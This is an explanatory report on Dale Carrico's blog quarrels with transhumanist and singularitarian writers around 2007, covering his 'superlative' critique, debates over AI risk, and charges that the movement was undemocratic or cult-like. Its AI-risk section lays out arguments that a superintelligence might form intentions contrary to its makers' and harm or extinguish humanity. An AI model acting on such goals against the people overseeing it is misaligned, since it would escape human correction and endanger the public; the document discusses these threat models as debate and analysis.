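# Dale Carrico's online disputes with transhumanist and singularitarian bloggers

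## Who argued with whom, and what was Carrico's basic objection?

Dale Carrico is an American critical theorist who received his doctorate in rhetoric from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005 and later taught there and at the San Francisco Art Institute. On his blog, Amor Mundi, he argued for years with transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits, and with singularitarians, who expect machines more intelligent than people to transform the world and want to make that outcome safe. The exchanges were most frequent in October 2007. They took place in blog posts and the comment threads beneath them, which was usual for the movement. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that "almost all transhumanist culture takes place online."

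Carrico supported technological development, but he thought it should be under democratic control and that everyone should share its benefits. He called this outlook technoprogressive, a word some of his opponents also used for themselves. The slogan at the top of his blog is "Using technology to deepen democracy, using democracy to ensure technology benefits us all", and he wanted a basic income, public research funding and access to experimental medicine for anyone who freely consents to it. He also knew his opponents' literature well. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist, wrote in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (2008) that Carrico was better acquainted with the ideology than any other antagonist Cannon knew of.

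### The opponents and their organisations

Carrico answered Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, more often than anyone else in the run of posts that ended on 31 October with Amor Mundi's *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007). He described Anissimov as a director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a co-founder of the Immortality Institute (which promoted radical life extension) and active in the World Transhumanist Association. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on Friendly AI, the singularitarians' name for a superintelligent machine built to care about humanity. Carrico called the institute "Robot Cult Ground Zero", using "Robot Cult" as a mocking term for transhumanist and singularitarian organisations and their followers.

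Giulio Prisco, an Italian information technology consultant, was a leader of the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's small international membership body. According to a journalist's report that Carrico excerpted on Amor Mundi (2007), the association had grown from 2,000 members to almost 5,000 in seven years, and Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, had donated $4 million "to the cause". George Dvorsky, a Canadian bioethicist, wrote the blog Sentient Developments and sat on the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both transhumanists, founded that think tank in 2004 to promote a technoprogressive view of new technology.

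### How close Carrico had been to them

The author note under Carrico's *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), on the IEET's website, lists him as a fellow from 2004 to 2008. If the note is right, he was a fellow throughout the October quarrel, and the institute was republishing his attacks on its own circle a day after he wrote them.

Carrico himself described these ties more distantly in those weeks. In his post about the journalist's report on a transhumanist conference in Chicago, he called himself a longstanding and sometimes acerbic critic of the movement, though he counted Hughes among his friends and colleagues. In November, again on Amor Mundi (2007), he introduced the IEET as a body that "sometimes graciously republishes material" of his. Both descriptions are consistent with the fellowship, but a reader would be unlikely to infer it from them.

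Prisco went further in his *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones* (2016), remarking in passing and without evidence that Carrico "used to be a transhumanist himself a few years ago". The timing is odd, because a few years before 2016 Carrico was writing about Robot Cults. By his own dating, he had published his first essay against this kind of futurism, "Transformation Not Transcendence", a few years before October 2007. Prisco may have been thinking of Carrico's fellowship at a think tank with transhumanist founders, but a fellow there need not have been a transhumanist. The evidence fits a critic who worked alongside transhumanists better than it fits a former one.

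The working relationship soured quickly. By February 2009, Amor Mundi (2009) called Hughes's democratic transhumanism a "presumably more progressive Robot Cult". Six years later, on Twitter, Carrico (2015), a former fellow of the IEET, pressed the writer Ramez Naam on whether he was still a fellow there and reminded him that two transhumanists had founded it.

### The superlative scheme

Carrico objected to what he called "Superlative Technology Discourse", and later "superlative futurology", by which he meant talk that promises superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance through technology. On 26 October 2007 he argued that each promise is a reduced version of an attribute that theologians give to God, and that each stands in for something people already make together by ordinary means. The wording for those ordinary means differs between his blog post and the IEET's copy.

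| Attribute of God | Superlative promise | Worldly counterpart (blog) | Worldly counterpart (IEET copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Reasonableness: well-founded belief in science, ethics, law and other fields | Warrant |
| Omnipotence | Supercapacitation (hugely enlarged powers), often superlongevity | Civitas: a culture built on consent, including health policy | Consent |
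| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth: shared problem-solving, public investment, private enterprise | Commons |

On Carrico's account, the promises in the second column take their emotional force from theology, which their believers disown, and their plausibility from ordinary science and policy. Medicine does lengthen lives, for example, so a forecast of superlongevity sounds like more of the same. But Carrico thought people were drawn to the movement by the old hope of escaping finitude rather than by better geriatric care, and that without this hope, the only substance left in superlongevity is healthcare. Anne Corwin, a sympathetic reader, agreed with this last point. She commented under the Chicago post on Amor Mundi that what people call life extension is just healthcare for the old that works as it should.

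Carrico compared the idea of "superintelligence" to the way a child who can't conceive of God imagines a bearded old man on a stone seat, because it reduces omniscience to something people might plan for. He added that the divine attributes were never consistent with one another. A being able to do anything would seem unable to know everything in advance, and it is hard to explain why a perfectly good being with both powers would allow so much suffering. He wrote that a humanity that became godlike would inherit these contradictions, and would still be finite and need other people.

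Carrico's underlying complaint is political. People produce knowledge, health and prosperity together and argue over them. In Carrico's view, superlative talk turns these into private wishes that a device will grant, so people no longer argue over them. This is why he wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology", and it led to his later charges that the movement was undemocratic and resembled a cult.

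Some of the pairings in the table are weak. Omniscience matches superintelligence well, but unlimited power has little to do with a very long life, which may be why "supercapacitation" appears in one version. Perfect goodness and plentiful goods are an even worse match, since goodness is a disposition and abundance is a matter of supply. The puzzles about omniscience also don't apply to a machine that is much cleverer than any person but doesn't know everything. Carrico granted that no technology could deliver the literal divine attributes, so the scheme is best read as an explanation of why these ideas attract people. He thought it an open question whether anyone could build the machines, but he did not rest his case on it. Even in his quarrel with Anissimov over Friendly AI, he mainly argued that talk of superintelligence does nothing to help people deal with the real dangers of software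 and automated weapons.

### Richard Jones joins in

Three days before the scheme appeared, Carrico gained an ally in Richard Jones, a professor of physics who had written a book on nanotechnology and was a senior adviser on the subject to Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Jones's post *We will have the power of the gods*, on the blog Soft Machines, took its title from a newspaper story about a forthcoming BBC series by the physicist Michio Kaku. In the story, Bostrom called advanced nanotechnology arguably the greatest existential risk of the century, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to "reprogram biology" away from cancer and heart disease within 10 to 15 years.

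Jones called the story a textbook example of what Carrico called superlative discourse. In such talk, people start from a real technology with interesting prospects, skip the questions it raises now or soon will, and go to the most radical projection anyone has made of it, without considering whether that projection is plausible. He credited the philosopher Alfred Nordmann with identifying the trick of insisting that everybody take a thing's consequences seriously because nobody can show that it is impossible. Jones objected that treating a future as settled leaves nothing for democratic discussion to decide. He also thought groups like the transhumanists were poor judges of how likely a particular outcome is, because they define themselves by their attachment to it.

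Jones's version doesn't depend on the theological comparison, so it is easier to test than Carrico's. A reader who finds the comparison far-fetched can still check whether a newspaper article slides from "possible" to "coming". Jones's version is also easier to read, as Carrico cheerfully admitted.

The transhumanists objected in Jones's comment section. A commenter whom Jones addressed as Giulio, evidently Prisco, wrote that grand visions give people the drive to work on present problems. Jones thought they could just as easily sap that drive, since people might not bother developing cheap solar cells if they expected molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposed machines for building products molecule by molecule, to soon make everything for free. Another commenter, Brian, asked for a definition of "superlative" and whether ten, twenty-five or a thousand extra years of life would qualify.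 Jones replied that the word implied a radical break with the present, and that a ten-year gain was a different class of claim from a thousand-year lifespan. Brian still found the term too subjective to be useful. He was right that Jones had no cutoff, but plenty of useful words lack one, and ten extra years are easy enough to distinguish from a thousand.

Jones also distrusted the transhumanist vision because it had hardly changed in 15 years. A commenter pointed out that warnings about climate change had hardly changed since the 1950s, and that was no reason to disbelieve them. This objection seems fair, since nobody can tell from a forecast's age alone whether it is dogma or correct.

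Anissimov argued against both Jones and Carrico. In a passage Carrico quoted on Amor Mundi, he denied that most transhumanists had a strong prior attachment to one outcome. He said they wanted longer, healthier lives and a higher standard of living from safe, cheap products, and that any who were attached to a specific outcome should give it up. Carrico answered that hundreds of millions of people, himself included, want those things, yet twenty years of organising had brought in only a few thousand members. He concluded that the movement must be offering something else. He found it in "The Gentle Seduction", a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler with a special place in transhumanist culture, in which a man promises a woman immortality, molecule-sized machines and an asteroid of her own.

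Carrico has the stronger argument about Anissimov's definition, because a description that fits nearly everyone cannot explain why a few people join. He did less to establish what the members believed, since he relied on one short story and neither man had any figures.

By the end of the month Jones had written another piece, "The Uses and Abuses of Speculative Futurism". In the passages that Carrico reproduced on Amor Mundi (2007), Jones said transhumanists did not realise how few informed outsiders found the full version of molecular manufacturing plausible. He listed artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, among the advances that need conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Some critics had accused him and Carrico of wanting to restrict the imagination. Jones replied that the transhumanists were the ones who lacked imagination,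 because they had one ageing picture of the future and could not conceive of the many others.

### Why argue with a few thousand people?

Carrico kept insisting that these groups were marginal, but one of the two reasons he gave on 31 October for criticizing them anyway was that their influence was out of proportion to their numbers. He argued that their taste for rule by experts and for technical fixes suits people who already hold power, and that their talk of transcendence and apocalypse stirs up passions just when the public needs to think clearly about technology. He called the influence "disproportionate and deranging" in a statement that the P2P Foundation reprinted in *The necessary critique of transhumanism*.

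His other reason was that an extreme case shows a common attitude in pure form. Few legislators who favour free markets quote Ayn Rand, but reading her makes their assumptions easier to see. He thought transhumanism similarly exposes an attitude that runs through much respectable talk about technology. He had just come across a 1929 passage in which Henry Ford predicted that aeroplanes, radio and cinema would soon bring the world to complete understanding. Ford was right about the aeroplanes but not about the understanding they would bring, which is close to Carrico's own view of what machines can and cannot settle.

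The post of 31 October offers more assertion than evidence about influence. Thiel's donation, which Carrico had discussed earlier in the month, is some evidence. Jones's newspaper story is stronger evidence, because it presented Bostrom and Kurzweil in a national daily as authorities on the coming century. The story also supports the diagnostic argument, since Kaku, a television physicist speaking to a general audience, sounded much like them. Years later Jones summarised the continuity between mainstream and superlative futurology, and in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015) Carrico found little to disagree with in that summary.

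### The record

Much of this report's account of the opponents' side in October 2007 comes from Carrico. He quoted Anissimov a sentence or half a sentence at a time, with jokes in between, so the wording may be exact, but the order of the argument and its qualifications are missing. Jones's second post is also quoted here from Carrico's extracts. Carrico's long extracts from Jones's first post closely match the original on Soft Machines, and he marked his cuts. But Jones was on his side, so Carrico may have quoted him more fairly than he quoted Anissimov.

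Some of the opponents' own words survive, including comments by Prisco and Brian under Jones's post. A long comment under the Chicago post on Amor Mundi is evidently Anissimov's, since the writer mentions co-founding the Immortality Institute in 2002. It disputes, for instance, Carrico's account of how transhumanist organisations are funded, saying that they get most of their money from many small donations.

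The IEET's copy of the scheme, dated 27 October 2007, has "superlongevity" where Carrico's blog now has "supercapacitation". He was still writing "superlongevity" on 31 October, and the newer word appears in the abstract of his *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013). He probably revised the blog post some time after the quarrel, so the IEET's copy is the better guide to what his opponents were answering.

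## What did they disagree about on the risk from AI?

Carrico and Anissimov argued about artificial intelligence point by point in "Debating Singularitarians", which Carrico posted on Amor Mundi on 29 October 2007. Anissimov had left a comment under the previous day's post, explaining why the Singularity Institute thought its work a high moral priority, and Carrico answered it a line or two at a time. Pieced together from Carrico's quotations, Anissimov's argument runs like this:

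1. Technologies that enhance intelligence are coming, and the only open question is when.
2. They will upset the existing order, because enhanced people or AIs will become much smarter than the smartest humans.
3. If the result is a superintelligence, the outcome could be grim unless it cares about humanity as a whole. A few thousand Europeans, Anissimov pointed out, enslaved native populations of millions with only somewhat better technology.
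4. People therefore have a duty to make a caring superintelligence as likely as possible, which means giving such machines altruistic goals from the start. The Singularity Institute was the only organisation pursuing this "in a structured manner".

Anissimov later put the third step more starkly. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity* (2011), he wrote that powerful AIs would have "no automatic reason to be friendly to us", and that extinction was likely unless we gave them human morality.

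### "If" or "when"?

Carrico rejected the first step. He wrote that there was still an "if" about whether AI research would succeed, and that a person could say so without believing anything supernatural about the human mind. He added that a "when" may be so distant that it amounts to an "if". This is a reasonable reply to a claim about AI, but Anissimov's sentence was about "intelligence enhancement technologies" in general, including ways of improving people, and that broader claim is easier to defend. Anissimov switched between the two claims without saying so, and Carrico answered the one about AI.

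Carrico also asked for an explanation of "Friendly Seed AGI" in a sentence or two (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a "seed" is a first version that then improves itself). He asked what "intelligence" meant, in what respects the machine would be smarter, and how its abilities would depend on its having a body. He thought people already showed greater intelligence by cooperating, and he supported a basic income partly because it would give citizens time to cooperate more.

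This objection weakens the singularitarians' remedy more than their warning. A machine that outdid people at science, persuasion and war would be dangerous whether or not anyone had a good definition of intelligence. But an organisation trying to build a friendly machine can't tell whether it has succeeded unless it knows what counts as friendly.

In the comments under his *Superlative Summary* (2007), Carrico refused to discuss whether or when superintelligent machines might arrive until their advocates could say what "intelligent" meant. Yet in the same reply he estimated the likelihood of two routes to advanced AI, deliberate construction and evolution from computer viruses (Hughes's idea). He offered no evidence but put both "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was a waste of time.

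Carrico was more careful on 29 October. He wrote that he did not claim to be certain that nothing like these scenarios would happen, and that he did not entirely dismiss the "5% risk" singularitarians liked to cite, although he thought they had made the number up.

### The chain of ifs

When Anissimov brought up a superintelligence that might not care about humanity, Carrico typed out a long row of "ifs" and said that Anissimov might as well be talking about the return of Jesus or the arrival of flying saucers. He thought the scenario was almost irrelevant once it was properly qualified, and that the singularitarians made it look relevant again by exaggerating the disaster at the end.

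Suppose a catastrophe requires five things: such a machine is possible, someone builds it, it doesn't care about people, it gains the power to harm them, and nobody stops it. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%, but at 80% each it is about 33%. So a long chain of conditions may leave a negligible risk or a very large one, depending on how likely each condition is, and neither man had defensible estimates of that.

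Carrico was also a little unfair about where Anissimov had been overconfident. Anissimov did say "if" when he discussed superintelligence. He left out the qualifications earlier, in claiming that enhancement was a matter of "when" and was "bound to" upset the existing order.

The weaker step in the argument is from "no automatic reason to be friendly" to probable extinction. A 2016 post on Econlib made this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and its best-known thinker. It argued that no species is automatically nice, so the argument needs the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". The post called that premise plausible, but only because many governments would build such machines on purpose. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter, and added that timelines are the hardest part to forecast.

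### Who would build it, and what should people do?

Carrico was also more worried about powerful institutions than about rogue machines. He wrote that if the Singularity Institute ever came close to building its "Robot God", his mocking name for a superintelligent machine, the authorities would close the laboratory and jail the staff, and would be right to do so. Apart from the institute, he thought only "corporate-militarists" would have the resources, the will and the permission to build one. He expected them to misuse automated weapons, malware and information-warfare tools.

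He therefore advised anyone who feared hostile machines to take up politics and campaign to end secret military budgets and operations, make war unprofitable, support war crimes tribunals, and establish international policing of malware and strict conventions on automated weapons. He thought talk of superintelligence added nothing to this work and made it easier to frighten the public into paying for expensive centralised programmes.

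These measures are sensible, and some would make it harder for an army to build a dangerous AI in secret. They would do much less to prevent accidents, because a company working in full public view could still give a machine the wrong goals.

In a September 2007 talk published by the IEET, Hughes called general AI "probably very dangerous" because it might magnify the malicious and stupid intentions of the people in charge of it, and might also form its own intentions contrary to theirs.

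Some of Carrico's readers disagreed with him about who could build general AI. Nick Tarleton, a young singularitarian, argued in the comments under Carrico's *Still More on Superlativity* (2007) that a small group with modest resources might be able to develop it, or molecular nanotechnology. If so, the large social forces that Carrico stressed would matter less than which group succeeded first. Tarleton thought this was mainly a technical question and that Carrico was dodging it. Carrico replied that the demand for technical debate always drew attention to imaginary futures and away from the harm that talking about them was doing in the present.

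A commenter under *Superlative Summary* recalled an embarrassing episode for the small-group theory. In 2004, a man on SL4, a singularitarian mailing list, had reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI. The commenter put the chance of that at "a fat zero". A graduate student sympathetic to the singularitarians, who posted as "Utilitarian", agreed that it was close to zero. Talented computer scientists had failed repeatedly, the student wrote, so any successful project would need extraordinary people.

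But Utilitarian concluded that published safety research would be available to every later project, including corporate and military ones, which Carrico hadn't considered. This seems right. If Carrico was right that only large institutions could build the machine, that was a reason to have the research ready for them, and the researchers didn't need to build anything.

### The lookout and the goofog

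The day before "Debating Singularitarians", Carrico had answered a blogger called Roko, who had accused him of wanting to ban imagination. Roko argued on the blog Transhuman Goodness that people could see less and less far ahead because technological change was accelerating. A thousand years ago, they would have had ample warning of anything even moderately new. Roko said they now needed someone to look further ahead, and compared transhumanists to the lookout in a ship's crow's nest. When transhumanists warned of general AI or advanced nanotechnology, Roko thought, people shouldn't treat it as certain, "because there's a good chance that we're wrong", but they should start making contingency plans.

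Carrico denied that technological change as a whole was accelerating. He wrote that some kinds were speeding up, others were stalling or failing, and others were combining in unexpected ways.

Carrico answered the rest with a parody about a Professor Zed, whose underground jungle laboratory holds a deadly substance called goofog that may escape. He grants that the story is probably nonsense, but asks whether everyone won't feel stupid, even if the chance is only 5%, for not having given a billion dollars to the Technotastic Institute for Stamping out Goofog and Other Arbitrary Awfulnesses. If a billion deaths aren't enough to persuade people, he offers to make it two billion, or five. The money would then not go to neglected diseases or renewable energy.

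The parody works well against arguments that substitute large stakes for evidence. A 5% chance of a billion deaths means an expected 50 million deaths, so spending a billion dollars to remove the danger would cost $20 per life saved. Raising the toll to five billion lowers the cost to $4 without any new evidence about Professor Zed. Anyone can invent a goofog, and a person who reasoned this way would have to pay to stop them all.

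It doesn't work when there is independent evidence for the probability. Asteroids have hit the Earth before, and astronomers can track the ones that might hit it again. Utilitarian said serious spending on asteroid searches had come too late because people waited for too much certainty.

In 2007, the evidence for a risk from AI was stronger than the evidence for the goofog but weaker than the evidence for the asteroid. Human brains prove that matter can be intelligent, and nothing similar supports Professor Zed's claim. But we can't infer from them how hard it is to build a machine that can do the same things, or whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5% or 0.05%.

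Carrico also made Roko's request sound bigger than it was. The passages he quoted don't mention 5% or a billion dollars, and Roko admitted there was a good chance of being wrong. Roko's weakest argument was that relativity and quantum mechanics had once sounded silly too. They had, but physicists accepted them because experiments supported them.

### What would have counted as evidence?

Utilitarian, a student, had already made a better version of Roko's case in September, under *Still More on Superlativity*. Utilitarian asked which developments in AI would justify serious work on safety and suggested several, including translation better than that of nine in ten human translators, computer vision that recognised objects better than people do, and readable proofs of major open problems in mathematics.

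In reply, jfehlinger, a regular commenter on Carrico's side, agreed that those would be "pretty interesting developments". But he said public discussion of nuclear weapons should have begun in about 1939, when physicists already knew a bomb was technically possible, and that nobody had shown that AI was.

Utilitarian answered that some precautions take longer than the warning allows. Governments could have planned the hotline and other Cold War safeguards before anyone had the bomb. The student thought human-level AI extremely unlikely within ten years but could not confidently rule it out within a few decades, and named Google and Microsoft among those who might gather the necessary talent. Uncertainty was a reason to spend less, but not for spending nothing. If 90% of new HIV drugs fail in trials, a new one is still worth a tenth of what a certain success would be.

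This is an answer to the goofog parody that Carrico wrote a month later, but the comparison with drugs has a weakness. Drug companies know their failure rate from many earlier trials, while nobody had a similar record for superintelligent machines.

jfehlinger had a technical reason for his doubts. He relied largely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that programmers could not capture common sense and practical skill in a set of facts and rules. He found it less implausible that someone might simulate a brain, given enough computing power. His objection was therefore to one way of building AI, the one he thought most singularitarians had in mind.

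### Yudkowsky

On 31 October Carrico mentioned that he had recently had "a set of exchanges" with Yudkowsky, who seemed to him to imagine himself a latter-day George Orwell. Carrico did not repeat Yudkowsky's arguments, so the remark is evidence only of his opinion of Yudkowsky.

In a comment on Carrico's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), jfehlinger, who had once admired Yudkowsky, described three stages in Yudkowsky's thinking. About ten years earlier, Yudkowsky thought humanity's task was to survive long enough to create a greater intelligence, whatever happened to people afterwards. A few years later he thought AI would rescue humanity, and that more people died with every second of delay. By 2007 he saw AI itself as the main threat, and thought the task was to prove mathematically that a machine would be friendly.

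jfehlinger found the first stage noble and the third contemptible. He also thought it convenient that a man who said his methods were too dangerous to publish never had to produce anything. That is a fair suspicion, but the changes of mind don't count against Yudkowsky's final view. Someone who came to see a real danger in his own project would change his mind in much the same way. Utilitarian, who had found the early writings appalling, thought Yudkowsky had improved.

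A commenter under *Superlative Summary* also reproduced a technical dispute from SL4 in 2004. One member wanted to design an AI that could not possibly leave the range of desirable behaviour. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, suspected that this was impossible for a highly intelligent machine that could rewrite itself, and that its makers would always be dealing with probabilities. Yudkowsky found this odd because he saw intelligence as an ability to choose between futures. He wrote that, by Goertzel's reasoning, he would have to fear deciding to turn himself into a pumpkin if he became smart enough.

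Yudkowsky's reply is reasonable for a machine that already has the right goals, because greater intelligence should help it keep them. But the reply doesn't explain how the builders can give it those goals, and Anissimov's case for the Singularity Institute depended on their being able to.

### How the forecasts turned out

On 24 October 2007, Carrico and Anissimov each predicted what would happen in about twenty years. That period ends in October 2027, but most of the results are already clear.

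Carrico was wrong to think that Yudkowsky, unlike Drexler, would probably be forgotten. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning about superintelligence that became a New York Times bestseller.

Carrico also expected Robot Gods to stay where they were in 2007, on the science fiction shelves. As late as January 2016 he wrote on Amor Mundi that AI "has never yet arrived". His prediction about Robot Gods is still literally true, since nobody has built a machine with godlike powers. But he was dismissing the whole subject, and it is no longer confined to science fiction. By 2026 AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics, one of the developments on Utilitarian's list, and governments had been holding summits on the dangers of advanced AI since 2023.

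The systems that changed this learn from enormous amounts of data, so Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules doesn't apply to them. Their builders also didn't have to agree on a definition of intelligence first.

Anissimov expected majorities to direct research money to Yudkowsky's kind of general AI and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Carrico called it absurd to think that majorities would endorse either by name, and he was right. Companies have supplied most of the enormous sums spent on general AI, and no electorate voted for it. Molecular nanotechnology has had far less support.

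Carrico's remark about corporate and military builders has held up well, at least about the corporate ones. Companies built the most capable systems. The Singularity Institute never came close to building one, so his prediction that the authorities would jail its staff went untested. Utilitarian was even more accurate, naming Google. Carrico didn't foresee that companies would announce superintelligence as their goal and continue undisturbed.

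Prisco wrote in January 2016 that superintelligent AI, molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading weren't "arriving anytime soon". He has been right about nanotechnology and uploading. He was much too relaxed about AI, although whether he was wrong depends on how far a machine must exceed human ability to count as superintelligent. The dates given by the most excitable forecasters in 2007 haven't passed either. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Ronald Bailey (2007) opened his report on a Singularity Institute conference of about 600 people with a question set in 2030, "or by 2050 at the latest".

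Carrico would probably reject this comparison. In April 2009 he wrote on Amor Mundi that the dispute "isn't a question of 'predictions'", because people would not escape error, weakness or death on any timeline. Anissimov had by then openly embraced superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance as goals, and Carrico replied in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009) that they were not the kind of thing anyone could achieve. Progress in AI can't refute this claim, because it is about what people are really longing for. But he also put the chance of advanced AI close to zero, which now looks like a bad estimate.

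Carrico's complaint about the singularitarians' misplaced certainty was fair, even though his own estimate was worse than theirs. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks back at the idea of a fast take-off, in which AI far surpasses human ability in a short time. It argues that nobody should have been very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s, because its advocates had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments.

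Events since 2007 have made the first two steps of Anissimov's catastrophe argument far more credible, but they have not settled whether the argument is sound. The third step is about how a machine much smarter than people would treat them. The absence of a disaster so far is poor evidence about that, because nobody has yet built a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. The fourth step depends on whether anyone can reliably give such a machine the goals they intend, and developers' methods for doing this with today's weaker systems are still imperfect.

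## Was the movement undemocratic, and was it a cult?

On 24 October 2007, in the same exchange as the twenty-year forecasts, Anissimov asked Carrico to suppose that a majority chose to fund Yudkowsky's kind of AI and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, then asked, "Who would you be to question the democratic outcome?" Carrico answered in Amor Mundi's *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007) that he would be a citizen with a mind of his own and a right to free speech. He said he would abide by the decision and try to change it, but might break the law and accept the penalty if he objected strongly enough.

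Anissimov explained in the comments that he had used a figure of speech. He meant only that a democrat who loses a vote is "stuck" with the result, even if they keep arguing. Carrico had just said much the same.

Anissimov disagreed with Carrico's claim that superlative talk tends to weaken democracy, and had often taken it as a personal insult. Carrico replied that the claim wasn't about anyone's motives, and that he generally believed Anissimov was the ardent democrat he said he was. People can have effects they don't intend. A homeowner who opposes new flats on his street may have nothing against tenants, but rents still go up. Carrico found unintended antidemocratic tendencies at least as troubling as open hostility to democracy, because a reasonably healthy democracy soon pushes its declared enemies to the margins.

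He thought superlative talk did this partly by making political problems look technical, so that experts seemed the right people to settle them, and partly by stressing urgency. Four days later, answering Roko's comparison of transhumanists to a ship's lookout, he wrote on Amor Mundi that the emphasis on acceleration "too easily becomes an alibi for elitist circumventions of democracy". The alibi would be that the danger is close, only a few people can see it, and there is no time to ask everyone else.

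### What evidence was there?

Evidence for a structural claim has to be about effects, such as whether people who read superlative forecasts become more willing to leave decisions to experts, whether transhumanists take less part in ordinary politics than other people of their age and education, or whether any government has skipped a public debate because of them. Carrico had no such evidence. He said that the movement's followers were mostly privileged white men from North Atlantic countries, and that its ideas attracted libertarians, technocrats and racists, but he gave no names or figures. Even if he was right, this is evidence about who likes the ideas, not about their effects.

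Richard Jones came closest to offering data. He wrote in the comments that, in the public-engagement work he knew of, people fairly strongly supported nanotechnology for particular purposes such as medicine, but generally didn't react well to superlative rhetoric. This was evidence against Anissimov's hopes of a majority. It is also a problem for Carrico, because rhetoric that puts the public off is unlikely to mislead it, although it might still sway donors and officials. Jones added that research money mostly follows a consensus among scientists, so majorities don't choose projects in the way Anissimov's question assumed. He called this process "peer-to-peer", a term Carrico favoured, but it is also a kind of rule by experts.

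The best evidence for Carrico's claim was in a comment by Anissimov, though nobody in the thread remarked on it. Anissimov wrote that lobbying the public would show that his side had "no intention to circumvent democratic politics", and that a society could legitimately reject these technologies altogether. But he also hoped that not too many people would take self-improving AI seriously, because more projects would increase the danger of a rogue machine. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If publicity is dangerous, the safest plan is for a few trusted people to work quietly, and even a sincere democrat could reach that conclusion. Carrico had this sort of tendency in mind. Still, it was one remark, and Anissimov made it while explaining his plans in public to a hostile critic.

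Carrico put the charge differently in Amor Mundi's *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008). He granted that people with superlative hopes often have a politics, but thought it was almost always the politics of a subculture, because they had replaced concern for this world with an investment in an imagined one. James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, was a counterexample. The page on Carrico's own blog with Amor Mundi's *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense* (2007) also carries an invitation to a course Hughes was proposing, with sessions on Medicare and health insurance reform, disability, immigration and fairness between generations.

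### Prisco's answer

Prisco replied to the political charge in his 2016 review of Jones's book. Jones had worried that radical ideas such as mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer) could distort scientific priorities. Prisco answered that any opinion "distorts" priorities, that "influence" was the better word, and that all citizens in a democracy, including transhumanists, have the right to influence policy. He didn't want speculative research to take money from more urgent needs, and he compared such research to sending out scouts, who cost little and come back with useful findings.

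Prisco thought Carrico was the intolerant one, a man who "claims the right to tell people what they must think", although Prisco admitted that a rhetorician couldn't enforce this. The accusation is weak, because Carrico had told Roko in 2007 that he couldn't ban anything and wouldn't want to, and harsh criticism isn't a ban. Prisco was claiming for transhumanists the same right that Carrico had claimed against Anissimov's imaginary majority.

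Carrico had not denied that transhumanists may lobby, either. He objected to the effect of their ideas, and Prisco dealt with that only when he discussed the charge that transhumanism props up people who already have power. Prisco said there was "something true here". He wrote that powerful people exploit every trend and were doing so with the internet and Bitcoin, but that others were using technology to give power back to the public, and transhumanism belonged more properly to them. This implies that the same ideas can serve either side, which is plausible, but Prisco gave no example of transhumanism helping the public, and Carrico had given few of it helping the powerful.

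### Better medicine, or something more?

The cult charge rests on a dilemma that Carrico first sketched on 26 October 2007 in "Sanewashing Superlativity". The title is one of the earliest known uses of "sanewashing", which journalists later applied to coverage that makes extreme politicians sound reasonable. Carrico meant that Anissimov was making his own movement sound reasonable by describing its aims so mildly.

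By August 2009 Carrico had turned the complaint into an explicit either/or, again on Amor Mundi:

- Transhumanists may simply want better healthcare, software and manufacturing. In that case almost everyone agrees with them, and nobody needs to join a movement.
- Or they want something at odds with the way people already pursue those things. In that case what they want has nothing to do with science, and members get faith and the company of fellow believers out of it.

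In 2007, Anissimov denied that most transhumanists were attached to particular outcomes and said they were defined by a desire for "a much wider space of morphological diversity", or many more kinds of body than people have now. Carrico dismissed this as ordinary tolerance plus pro-choice politics. He was too quick, because plenty of people who support legal abortion have no interest in new kinds of body. But Anissimov's definition is too broad, because it also fits Carrico, who defended people's freedom to alter their bodies in unconventional ways.

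In 2009 Anissimov embraced superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He thought they were "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing and neither blew itself up nor fell under a global fundamentalist dictatorship. He saw no guarantee that they would come in his lifetime, "but why not try?" Carrico called "inevitable" the language of a fundamentalist, but he ignored the word "seemingly" and Anissimov's conditions.

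The two answers are partly compatible, because a person can want a very long life and keep an open mind about how to get it. On 24 October 2007, Anissimov said that reasonable transhumanists would abandon their pet projects if these proved untenable. He added that he wasn't very keen on molecular nanotechnology, because it would make faster computers possible and so increase the danger from AI. But he also said in 2007 that a yearning for such outcomes should not define a transhumanist. Two years later he offered them as a summary of what transhumanists want, so Carrico had described the movement's aims more accurately than Anissimov had.

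### The case of life extension

In 2009 Carrico went further and denied that these were goals at all. He wrote that wanting to live for thousands of years has no particular effect on what people do, except to show which group they belong to.

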